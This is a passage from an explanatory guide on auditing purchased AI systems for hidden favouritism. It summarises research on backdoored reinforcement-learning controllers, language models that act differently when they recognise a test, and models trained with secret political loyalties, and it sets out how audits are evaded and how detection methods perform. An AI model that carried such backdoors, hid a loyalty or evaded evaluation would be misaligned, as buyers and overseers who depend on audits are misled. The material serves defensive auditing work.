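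These findings are somewhat reassuring for a buyer who trusts the seller, but they are little evidence about a seller who deliberately trains a model to exploit the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model pursues the goals it should) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A buyer's auditor should also be free to report that a test was inconclusive.

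A test can also show favouritism that would not appear in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' ability to detect when they are being tested, notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. A buyer who finds favouritism only in an artificial setting should repeat the test in a realistic one before accusing anyone.

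### Keeping the test secret and realistic

If the seller delivers the model as a file, the buyer can record the file's checksum and only then choose the test scenes, so the seller can't tailor the model to them. To be fair to an honest seller, the contract can still state the pass criteria in advance, as long as the scenes stay secret. Once the seller has seen the scenes, the buyer needs new ones to test the next update.

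The buyer should also choose the test data. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that picks the records an auditor uses to measure discrimination. The auditor measured disparate impact, which is the approval rate of the worse-treated group divided by that of the better-treated group. Auditors often require a ratio of at least 0.8. The company tried to pick a sample that would raise this ratio and still pass seven statistical checks of whether it represented the full data.

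| Data | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US population survey | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |

On the bank data, a badly skewed model looked perfectly even-handed in a sample of 2,000 records. Doubling the sample reduced the scope for deception in all four cases, though the income and bank models still reached the 0.8 mark. The simulated company knew which checks the supervisor would run, so a supervisor who keeps the checks secret should get better results. The checks also compare the sample with the full data, so a city that has only the scenes the seller supplied cannot run them.

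Recorded traffic is a better source of scenes because it contains real fleets, faulty detectors and uneven arrivals. But a recording shows how drivers responded to the old signals. If the new controller turns a light green earlier, the cars waiting there would move earlier too, but in a plain recording they still move at the old time. The city should replay only the arrivals at the edge of the network and let simulated vehicles respond from there. Otherwise it may miss a trigger that unfolds over several steps and depends on the controller's earlier actions.

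The most realistic test is on site. Before accepting the controller, the city can install it at a few junctions and drive pairs of vehicles through them, with one vehicle in each pair carrying a fleet transponder, used with the fleet's permission. At ten minutes a pair, 71 pairs take about 12 hours. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way. An on-site test covers only the weather, dates and traffic that occur while it runs, so the city should still simulate other conditions.

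### Ferrara's differential probing

Ferrara proposes a more systematic way to find out whether a model reacts to signs of a test. In his protocol, Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing, the tester keeps the task fixed, varies the input along five axes, one at a time, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes on each. For an assistant that ranks bids, the axes could work as follows.

| Axis | What the buyer varies |
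|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Wording and layout of the request |
| Metadata | Account, connection and system settings |
| Actor identity | Whether the user seems to be a purchasing clerk, a researcher or a regulator |
| Distribution fingerprint | Whether the bids resemble published examples or the buyer's own files |
| Oversight signature | Whether the text mentions monitoring or an audit |

The result is five numbers, one for each axis. A model without a defeat device should show small, roughly equal changes on all five. A large change on one axis and small ones elsewhere would suggest that the model uses that kind of cue to decide how to behave. The tester needs only black-box access and can compare the numbers across models from different sellers.

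Nobody has validated the protocol. Ferrara presents it as part of a research agenda, reports no experiments with it, and lists its validation as future work. He also notes that the protocol can identify which cue matters but not how the model uses it, and that it would miss a trigger outside its five listed axes. A trigger that reacts to the probing itself might be one example.

A more basic gap for a buyer worried about favouritism is that all five axes concern signs of who is asking and why, not who benefits. A controller that favours the fleet both in the test and on the street would produce a small number on every axis. The buyer has to add the beneficiary as another axis, which means running a paired test at each setting of the other five. Varying one axis at a time also misses a rule that needs two conditions at once. If the assistant favours a supplier only when the request comes from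 a clerk and the bids look genuine, a tester who starts from a researcher's account with textbook bids and changes one thing at a time will see no difference.

A large change on one axis may also be harmless. For example, an assistant may well write more carefully for a regulator than for a clerk. It is much harder to justify picking a different winning bid, so the buyer should measure which bid the assistant picks and ignore how it writes.

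Despite these gaps, the list is easy to use as a checklist for designing pairs. A buyer can't treat finding no difference within the pairs as evidence of honesty until someone has tested the protocol on models with known hidden rules and counted how many it detects.

### Why one audit interface is not enough

A seller that hosts the system can also run one model for the auditor and another for everyone else. Researchers have mostly studied this in fairness audits, where a company under investigation answers questions through an interface it controls. A buyer faces the same problem when the seller provides a test account.

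In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who can only send questions and read the answers can't detect manipulation if the answers meet the pass mark. They assume that the company knows the questions and how the auditor will score the answers. If its real system would fail, the company looks for a set of answers that would pass and sends those instead. An honest company with a fair system could have sent the same answers, so they don't reveal the manipulation. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can replace those answers in the same way.

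A dishonest seller may need to change very few answers to pass a fairness audit. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum for demographic parity, which compares two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap that exceeds the limit by one percentage point.

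They also recount a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results then looked cleaner than what users saw. Meta could do this without a second model because it knew what the regulators searched for.

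The seller can also pass the test honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that must keep its answers to the $B$ audited cases but may change all others. If $N$ is the number of cases in which a different answer would widen the gap between the groups, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group, the company can always widen the gap by at least

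$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

when $B$ is smaller than $N$. With two groups of 1,000 people, 1,000 cases worth changing and an audit of 400, that is 0.6, or 60 percentage points. The result assumes a model flexible enough to memorise any set of answers, and in experiments with ordinary classifiers the deviations were smaller. For a delivered model a checksum rules out the change altogether, which is a strong reason to prefer delivery.

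### Adding a source the seller does not control

Garcia Bourrée and Le Merrer's group propose comparing a company's audit answers with a second source, such as the interface that ordinary customers use. If the auditor can match the two sources exactly, one mismatch is enough to expose the company. Usually the auditor can't match them exactly. In their example, the audit interface has a field for an applicant's sex, but the customers' form has only a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name, which works 94.2% of the time for French names.

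The auditor therefore has to ask whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. If the guess is right with probability $a$ and the company has manipulated a share $\gamma$ of the answers, a mismatch occurs with probability

$$\gamma a + (1-\gamma)(1-a).$$

For an honest company, $\gamma$ is zero and mismatches come only from guessing errors. In 127 comparisons there would be about 7 mismatches on average, and the auditor would accuse the company at about 12.

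The method assumes that the company does not manipulate the second source for the auditor's benefit, so the auditor has to look like an ordinary customer. It also assumes that the auditor gets $a$ from an outside source, such as a census. If the company supplies $a$, it can understate the accuracy of the guesses and pass off its manipulation as guessing errors, and detection then provably fails.

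Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with US census data. The real model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, and the audit version turned 32% of the women's refusals into approvals, enough to pass the 0.8 mark. They report a 70% chance of detection with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. About 340 cross-checks raised this to 100% but left fewer queries for measuring the unfairness.

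These figures alone aren't reliable enough for planning a budget. With $\gamma = 0.32$, the formula above predicts about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons. That would make detection nearly certain, so the formula doesn't explain the reported 70%. The simulation may count manipulated answers differently, since only women's refusals changed. The paper also gives a formula for the number of cross-checks that guarantees detection, but as printed it uses a manipulation rate that is negative for every possible approval rate. Comparing two sources doesn't depend on either formula, and a buyer can simulate its own case to find how many comparisons it needs.

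An ordinary business buyer may find the second source easy to arrange. It can open an account under another name, where the seller's terms allow it, or ask an existing customer to submit some of the same questions. Comparing the answers shows whether the seller treats the auditor specially, but a model that favours its beneficiary on every account will pass, so the buyer still needs paired tests through the ordinary account.

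### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't get a second set of answers may still know many of the right ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who rejects any company that makes too many errors on a set of cases with known outcomes. This can catch a company that changes its answers to look fair, because the changes will usually make some of them wrong.

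The test works only if the company doesn't know the auditor's cases. The paper proves that a company that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate, assuming that an honest company can meet the auditor's standard and that some fair set of answers also meets it. Public benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for the test.

With private cases, the paper derives a detection rate by further assuming that every model accurate enough to pass is equally likely. The rate depends on how uneven the known outcomes are between the groups, relative to the number of errors the auditor tolerates, so it rises with more uneven outcomes and a stricter auditor. If the known outcomes are perfectly even, the auditor detects nothing, because changing the answers towards equality doesn't move them away from the known outcomes.

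In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with US employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so an honest company's model makes few errors and the auditor can be strict. A larger test should similarly help a buyer check answers to clear questions, such as whether a bid arrived on time, but it should help little with judging which of two decent bids is better.

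The test cases also have to stay hidden from the seller in practice. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that most research on manipulated audits assumes the auditor is trustworthy, and instead considers an auditor who colludes with the company. The buyer should choose and pay the auditor, and nobody with access to the cases should have a reason to please the seller.

### Hiding the questions, or looking inside

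The buyer can hide which answers it will use instead of hiding who is asking. In the scheme of Godinot and colleagues, the seller has to answer many more cases than the auditor will use and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them, using a cryptographic method that hides the selection from the seller. A seller who wants to hide unfairness has to change answers throughout the larger set, which makes the seller easier to catch with check questions whose true answers the auditor already has.

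If the seller has changed $m$ of $n$ answers, and a check question escapes its notice with probability $q$, then $k$ check questions expose it with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

This formula has the same form as the one for random testing. With two changes in 400 answers, $q = 0.8$ and five check questions, the chance of detection is only 2%. In calculations based on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, hiding the selection often roughly doubled that chance. But it stayed very small for the hate-speech data even with 50 check questions, because one group was much smaller than the other and the seller had to change few answers. The calculations also assume enough changes to pass, and a clever seller might manage with fewer. The auditor still needs a second source for the true answers to the check questions, such as the seller's public interface. The scheme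 makes that source more useful but doesn't replace it.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares how useful different resources are to an auditor. For measuring unfairness, more queries and more computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a company had reported the model's real answer, access to the internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models. A seller that falsifies answers could also falsify the internal readings it sends. A buyer who suspects manipulation should therefore ask to run the model on the buyer's own equipment before asking for more queries.

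## Checking a controller trained by reinforcement learning

Once a controller runs on the buyer's own equipment, the buyer can do more than test it on chosen scenes. They can filter its inputs, use a program to search for situations that trigger bad behaviour and, if they have the weights, examine the network's internal activity. Researchers have tried all of these methods on policies trained by reinforcement learning, but they mostly looked for sabotage rather than favouritism.

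In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the controller which action is right. It gets only a reward $r$ at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total of present and future rewards,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A controller may therefore brake now, at a small cost, to avoid a jam a minute later. An auditor who looks at that one action usually can't say whether it was a mistake. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* gives this lack of a correct answer at every step as one reason why backdoors in controllers are hard to detect.

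### A rigged car on a simulated ring road

*Stop-and-Go* (2020), the early experiment closest to a rigged purchase, concerns an automated car meant to prevent traffic jams. On a crowded ring road, small differences in speed grow into waves of braking and accelerating even without an obstacle. Earlier experiments with real cars had shown that one well-controlled car can smooth these waves out. The researchers simulated a 230-metre circuit with 21 vehicles, then a two-lane version with 21 in each lane. A policy trained by reinforcement learning drove one car. Its reward rose as all the vehicles stayed closer to the desired speed and changed speed less from moment to moment. On the single lane, a policy that had not been rigged removed the waves about 50 seconds after the researchers switched it on.

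The rigged policy did this job almost as well as the unrigged one, with an average total reward of 468.2 against 469.2. Normal performance fell by no more than 1% in any experiment, so a buyer who measured traffic flow would have accepted the car.

The trigger was a particular combination of speeds and distance between the automated car and the car in front, so another driver could cause it. In the "insurance attack", the driver in front slowed down, and the automated car sped up and hit that car from behind about a second later. The honest policy braked hard in the same situation. The rigged car crashed in all 20 starting arrangements of traffic that the researchers tried. It also crashed on the two-lane circuit, where it blocked one lane and set off waves in the other. In the "congestion attack", which the study reports only for the single lane, the car braked and then sped up again at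 the wrong moments. The waves returned, and some vehicles stopped completely.

The staged crash benefits the driver in front, who can claim on the insurance because many countries hold the driver behind responsible for such a collision. The congestion is sabotage, since nobody in the study gains from it.

The researchers then tried two detection methods that others had developed for image classifiers. Spectral signatures searches for a direction in the network's internal representation along which triggered samples stand apart from ordinary ones. Activation clustering sorts the activity in the network's second-last layer into two groups and scores how cleanly they separate, with a maximum of 1. Neither method could distinguish the 800 triggered samples from the 80,000 ordinary ones. The clustering score was 0.74 for ordinary data and 0.75 for data that included the trigger. A real buyer would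 be worse off, because both methods need triggered samples and the buyer has none.

A cruder check, which the study doesn't report, might have exposed the staged crash on the single lane. The trigger there depends only on the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. With 50 values for each of these three numbers, there are 125,000 combinations, and a computer can run a network this small on all of them in minutes at most. The buyer can then list every case in which the car speeds up towards a slower car just ahead. No honest policy is needed for comparison, because speeding up in those cases is always wrong. The congestion attack would be harder to spot, since braking is often reasonable.

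This check quickly becomes impractical with more inputs. The two-lane car also observes its neighbours in the other lane, so its inputs are nine speeds and gaps across five vehicles. With 50 values for each input, there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ combinations, which would take 62 years to check at a million per second. A controller with memory is even harder to check, because its action also depends on what happened before.

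### Filtering the controller's inputs

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed leaving the suspect policy as it is and cleaning what it observes. The defender records observations from runs that it knows to be free of triggers and calculates the directions in which they vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the controller receives

$$\hat{s} = U U^\top s$$

instead of the original observation $s$. This is called projection onto a safe subspace. Anything that never varies in honest runs disappears, such as a white square that an attacker adds to the corner of a game screen. The defender needs clean recordings but no access to the weights, and doesn't have to retrain anything.

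Bharti's group tested the filter on Atari video games. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Plan2Cleanse* to compare it with their own defence. In Pong, where 1 means winning every point, a rigged player averaged 0.03 with the trigger on screen and 0.97 once the filter was added. In Breakout, the filter raised the score from 16.3 to 21.5. The same player scored 22.9 with neither trigger nor filter, so filtering lowers performance slightly even when nothing is wrong. Filtering can also be slow. In the *Neural Activation Space* paper, it took several days on Breakout, longer than training the player.

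In-distribution triggers have defeated some of the defences in this section, including this filter, which can only remove what is absent from honest data. In the traffic example, the favoured fleet makes 2% of all trips, so its identification code appears throughout any recording of normal traffic and the filter is likely to let it through. A city that suspects the code can disconnect that input, unless it needs the input to give buses priority. This is cheaper than any filter, but it doesn't help if the controller can recognise the fleet's vans by their length or route.

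*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) adapts the idea to controllers in Open RAN, a type of mobile network that operators assemble from different suppliers' parts. Before the controller goes live, the operator runs it in a closed test cell and collects honest data there. The default is 2,048 observations, but the paper reports full recovery with as few as eight. The new method needs much less data, but it still assumes that the trigger lies outside the directions in which honest data vary, so it defends against artificial triggers but not against one made of ordinary traffic.

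### Reading the activity inside the network

The 2024 *Neural Activation Space* paper proposes looking for the trigger in the controller's neural activations instead of its inputs. The researchers trained one honest and one rigged policy to cross a small grid without stepping on lava. Both succeeded in about 95% of ordinary episodes, but the rigged one walked into the lava when individually ordinary squares formed a certain pattern.

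To build the detector, the researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons during 10,000 episodes without the trigger and set a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In a new episode, they counted the readings outside these ranges and raised an alarm if the count exceeded a threshold. The best version detected 92% of the episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without it. The method takes very little computing, but the defender needs both the controller's weights and episodes known to be free of the trigger.

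A false-alarm rate of 3% is high when the trigger is rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, then in 100,000 episodes the detector would catch 92 of the 100 real cases and raise 2,997 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms would be genuine.

The 92% is also probably optimistic. It comes from the best of nine detectors, each tried at 80 thresholds, on one rigged policy in one game. The researchers could tell which detector was best because they had episodes with the trigger. A buyer who has only honest episodes can choose a false-alarm rate but can't measure how many triggers the detector would miss. The paper's conclusion that triggers produce distinct activity, however well they are hidden in the environment, is too general, because the triggers in *Stop-and-Go* did not stand out when researchers clustered that controller's activity. The two studies used different tests, so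 the newer detector might work on the car, but a buyer would have to try it.

Other researchers train a detector on many policies they already know to be rigged or honest. The US research agency IARPA and the standards agency NIST have run a competition of this kind, TrojAI, with 300 policies for a similar lava game. A city buying traffic signals has only one controller, so it would need someone else to build a labelled collection of similar ones.

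Some more recent defences, such as *PolicyGuard* (2026), examine each step as the controller runs. This matters for a car, because a detector that needs a whole episode may raise the alarm only after a crash.

### Searching for situations in which the controller fails

A buyer who can't read the weights can still look for the trigger by trial and error. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) automates this search for two-player contests between simulated robots, where the trigger is certain moves by the opponent that make a rigged player lose. It uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent whose reward is the negative of the tested player's, so the opponent learns the moves that reduce that player's reward most.

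The opponent moves for 10 to 40 steps and then stands still for another 50 while the suspect's losses add up. The pause is necessary because a rigged player may take a while to fall over. If $N$ is the number of steps in which the opponent moves and $r_t$ the suspect's reward at step $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+50} r_t.$$

For four-legged "ant" robots, Guo and colleagues first measured this loss in 500 runs against an inactive opponent. They counted a sequence of moves as a trigger if its loss exceeded the median of those runs by about four standard deviations, estimated by a method that outliers hardly affect. For humanoid robots, they counted falls. The defender needs the simulator and the suspect controller's rewards, but not its weights or any clean data. Removing the backdoor afterwards requires retraining the policy.

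Guo and colleagues tested 50 rigged and 50 honest players for each type of robot and contest. They found a trigger in every rigged player and in none of the honest ones. But the sumo results are weak evidence, because the rigged sumo players often failed after almost any unusual move.

A search can fail from one starting position and succeed from another, so the buyer has to repeat it. Guo and colleagues report that three starts were enough to expose every rigged player. But the success rate per start was as low as 11.6% for some ant robots, and at that rate three independent starts would succeed only 31% of the time. Their claim probably applies to players that were easier to catch. At 11.6%, a buyer needs 25 starts for a 95% chance of exposing a rigged player. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card, so if that is the time for a single start, 25 starts would take about six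 days.

The *Plan2Cleanse* method, published in May 2026, has surpassed this approach. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique used in Go programs, instead of training an opponent. The search builds a tree of possible input sequences, tries some of them in a simulator, and devotes more of its remaining attempts to the branches that have lowered the suspect controller's performance most. It then replays the best candidates to confirm that they work reliably. The defender needs a simulator and black-box access to the controller.

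Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the two kinds of robot and on a simulated mobile network, where a rigged controller drops one customer's connection when another customer's phone sends certain signals. They trained ten rigged policies for each setting. The table gives the share of 500 starts from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Suspect controller | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
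|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor reacts almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor reacts sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor reacts rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Some of these backdoors are easy to find. Random moves exposed the ant robots about as often as *PolicyCleanse* did, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method works well. The last row is more relevant to a buyer, since a careful seller would probably want a backdoor that reacts rarely. The new method does far better there than the old one but still fails from about a quarter of the starts. It reported no triggers in honest policies.

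If each start has a 73.5% chance of finding the trigger, three independent starts would give a buyer a 98% chance. But the starts may not be independent, because a trigger missed from one start may be hard to reach from anywhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers. If a buyer thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor like the one in the last row, one unsuccessful search should lower that to about 1.4%. This is a useful reduction for a few hours of computing, but it assumes that the seller's backdoor is no harder to find than those in the experiment.

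Chen and colleagues also use the triggers found in the search to protect a controller in operation. When another party's action comes close to a known trigger, a planner simulates alternatives a few steps ahead and replaces the controller's action with the best one. In the mobile network, this restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, against 12.1 for a controller without a backdoor, and each correction took about 26 milliseconds. With humanoid robots, it raised the rigged player's winning rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A player without a backdoor won only 47.0%, so part of the gain must come from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. With ant robots, retraining by *PolicyCleanse* worked better than the planner, at 40.3% against 31.3%. The planner protects only against triggers the search has already found.

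Researchers can't always reproduce published success rates, so a buyer should treat them with caution. Chen and colleagues wanted to include SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it, in their study. They used the official code and exchanged several e-mails with its first author, but couldn't match the performance reported in the SHINE paper. Before paying for any of these methods, the buyer should ask the auditor to demonstrate it on a rigged controller of a similar type.

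### Searching for favouritism instead of failure

Both search methods would probably find the staged crash in *Stop-and-Go*, since a crash stops traffic and lowers the reward. They would miss the rigged traffic signals, because mean delay is 40 seconds with or without the favour. If the reward is based on mean delay, a search for low rewards will at most find situations that the signals handle badly, and every controller has some of those.

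The score in a search can be something other than the reward, however. Chen and colleagues point out that the defender can define which outcomes count as undesirable, as they did with falls. A city could combine this with the paired test. Let $a$ stand for the surrounding traffic and conditions, and let $W$ be the time that a vehicle waits. The search then looks for the $a$ that maximises

$$D(a) = W_{\text{other}}(a) - W_{\text{fleet}}(a),$$

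where the two runs differ only in whether the approaching vehicle belongs to the fleet. The program would look for the rainy rush hour by itself, so the buyer no longer has to guess the condition. It still has to name the suspected beneficiary, and it needs a separate search for each one.

In an exactly repeatable simulator, any $D$ other than zero needs an explanation, as in an ordinary paired test. In a simulator with random variation, the search will always turn up an apparent favour. If single differences have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the largest of 1,000 differences will average about 97 seconds even for an unrigged controller. The buyer therefore has to rerun the scene that gave the largest difference with fresh random numbers. The 71 pairs calculated for a 10-second favour would be enough to check one such scene.

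Searching for favouritism may also be harder than searching for failure. Tree search works well when it can approach the trigger in stages, as when a robot stumbles before it falls. If a favour is either fully on or fully off, every branch of the tree looks the same until the search happens to switch it on, so the method is probably no better than random testing. A favour that grows with the amount of rain or traffic should be much easier to find. None of the experiments described here tested a tree search for favouritism, so its detection rate is not yet known.

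### What changes with a purchased controller

*Stop-and-Go*, *PolicyCleanse*, the lava-grid study and *Plan2Cleanse* all used games or simulators. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, so they knew the triggers and could count how often a defence caught them. These experiments are good evidence that one method is better than another on the same backdoors, but much weaker evidence of how often a method would catch a commercial seller's backdoor.

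Most of the hidden behaviour was also dramatic. A robot that falls over or a phone that loses its connection is much easier to detect than a van that gets a green light 10 seconds early. Guo and colleagues admit that their method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argue that adapting would make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice. That is plausible if the attacker needs the suspect to lose a fight, but less convincing if a seller can profit from a small favour.

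Access is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues list eight earlier defences, of which six need the controller's weights and five need clean data. They count *PolicyCleanse* among the six, presumably because of its retraining step. A city whose controller arrives in a sealed cabinet can't use methods that read or change the weights. The city could connect it to a simulator and use *Plan2Cleanse*, but the cabinet may work only at the speed of real traffic. If each episode covers ten minutes, the 1,000 episodes for a single start take about a week. A buyer who gets the policy as a file can run it much faster and on several machines at once, so the file is worth asking for even if the weights are encrypted.

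Clean data is harder to get than these papers suggest. It is reasonable to assume that last year's recordings contain no strange white square, but a delivery van is on every street every day. If the van is the trigger, a buyer who doesn't know this can't produce a recording without it. The buyer could record traffic several times, leaving out a different suspected beneficiary each time, but this again depends on having the right list of suspects.

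The search methods don't need clean data, but they need a simulator the buyer can trust. A seller who supplies the simulator can leave out whatever triggers the favouritism. A city can instead use SUMO, the openly available traffic simulator from the *Stop-and-Go* experiments, with its own traffic counts. The city will have to build the connection to the controller or pay someone to build it, and should ask for the technical description of the controller's inputs before signing the contract.

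A search may flag a scene that never arises on a real street, but the city can still use the results to decide where to run its on-site test. If the search flags vans approaching from the depot during the evening rush, the city can send its pairs of vehicles along that route at that hour. If the difference appears there too, the city has evidence that doesn't depend on the simulator.

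## Auditing a language model for a hidden loyalty

Many organisations now let language models run office work and write software. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. An office assistant has far more ways to favour someone than a traffic controller does. The buyer can't list all its inputs or detect every favour by measuring one number, such as waiting time. But the buyer can ask the assistant about its loyalties, which is impossible with a traffic signal.

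Early research focused on fixed triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour.

### Auditing models loyal to one politician

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters whose hidden loyalty is triggered by a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase. The models encourage extreme acts that favour one politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views and wants to act on them. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intent, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

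The researchers then audited the models with black-box access, using five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue
- writing the beginning of what look like the model's private notes
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

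For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and ran each three times. They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds long conversations with another and a judge model scores the transcripts. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each of five levels of knowledge.

| What the auditor knows | Responses that revealed the loyalty, fixed techniques | Petri audits |
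|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from the original models |
| Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | No clear difference |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17% | Little or no difference |
| Both | 0% to 33% | Loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of audits |

Auditors who knew the condition under which the loyalty would appear, but not the politician it served, found nothing. Those who knew the politician but not the condition did better, and direct questions worked best for them, succeeding 10%, 17% and 10% of the time on the smallest, middle and largest models. Direct questions never worked for auditors who didn't know the politician, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* wrongly states that they never worked at all. A buyer with limited time should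 therefore work on the list of possible beneficiaries before the list of conditions.

The 17% is the share of responses that revealed the loyalty, not the share of audits that found it. If responses were independent, an auditor who asked 17 such questions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. Once the auditor knew the politician, each of the three models revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 responses. Where none of the 150 responses revealed the loyalty, the true rate could still be about 2%, and a buyer can easily send thousands of prompts.

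Recognising a revealing answer is harder than getting one, because language models under this kind of pressure often confess to hidden objectives they don't have. Lamerton and Roger told their judge model to accept a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour. They then checked by hand all 106 responses that the judge had flagged, and accepted 71. The unmodified models scored 0% after this check. A real auditor wouldn't know the right answers and would have to take false confessions seriously, including those from honest models. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest model.

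### Why an honest model can look loyal

In the Petri audits with full knowledge, the researchers read the transcripts and found the loyal behaviour in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 audits for the three loyal models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. It may have refused extreme requests less often, regardless of who benefited. An auditor who tested only for loyalty to this politician would have suspected the original model more than the rigged one.

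The samples are so small that the two small models may not differ. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 22% to 61% for the loyal model and 48% to 85% for the original. More audits would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't help an auditor who has no original model to compare with, and buyers usually don't have one.

The solution is a paired test, which uses a comparable person as a control. A model that helps extremists whatever their politics has a safety problem but no loyalty. Lamerton and Roger added four other politicians to their tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, again with the condition known. The fixed techniques produced apparent evidence of loyalty in 18% of 50 responses for the politician the model was loyal to, and in 4% to 8% for the others. In the Petri audits, that politician stood out on three of the four scores. When Petri was given only the name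 and not the condition, no politician stood out, because the loyalty hardly ever appeared.

The buyer can work out how many responses such a comparison needs. If $p_1$ is the rate for the suspected beneficiary and $p_2$ the rate for the control, then with the same error rates as in the paired tests of traffic signals, each needs

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

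responses. For 18% against 6%, that is about 110, or roughly twice as many as Lamerton and Roger used.

Buyers of an office assistant rarely need to test for political violence. They can instead give the model the same case twice, changing only the company name. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a hackathon participant's use of this test in July 2026 on a 7-billion-parameter model with a secret loyalty, supplied by the organisers. The model denied any loyalty when asked directly, but it recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for the control company and excused the same conduct by the other company. The report doesn't give the number of trials, so it is weak evidence of how often the test detects a loyalty, but the test takes little effort to try.

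### Searching over beneficiaries and conditions

An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the condition can try every combination. Lamerton and Roger propose comparing how often the loyal behaviour appears for each possible beneficiary under each possible condition. With 50 beneficiaries, 40 conditions and 20 runs of each combination, the search takes

$$50 \times 40 \times 20 = 40{,}000$$

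audits. They consider a brute-force search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. That depends on the buyer. If an audit cost one dollar and took ten minutes (invented figures), the search would cost 40,000 dollars and take less than three days with 100 audits running at once. A ministry could afford this for a system that drafts military assessments, though a small firm buying an e-mail assistant probably couldn't.

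The number of possible conditions is a bigger obstacle than the price of an audit. The loyalty in these models appeared only when several conditions were met at once, including a user with extreme views, a wish to act on them and signs that the conversation was real. Forty conditions make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Testing every group of three for 50 beneficiaries would take 494,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest using a threat model to choose the most likely candidates and treating conditions with similar meanings as one.

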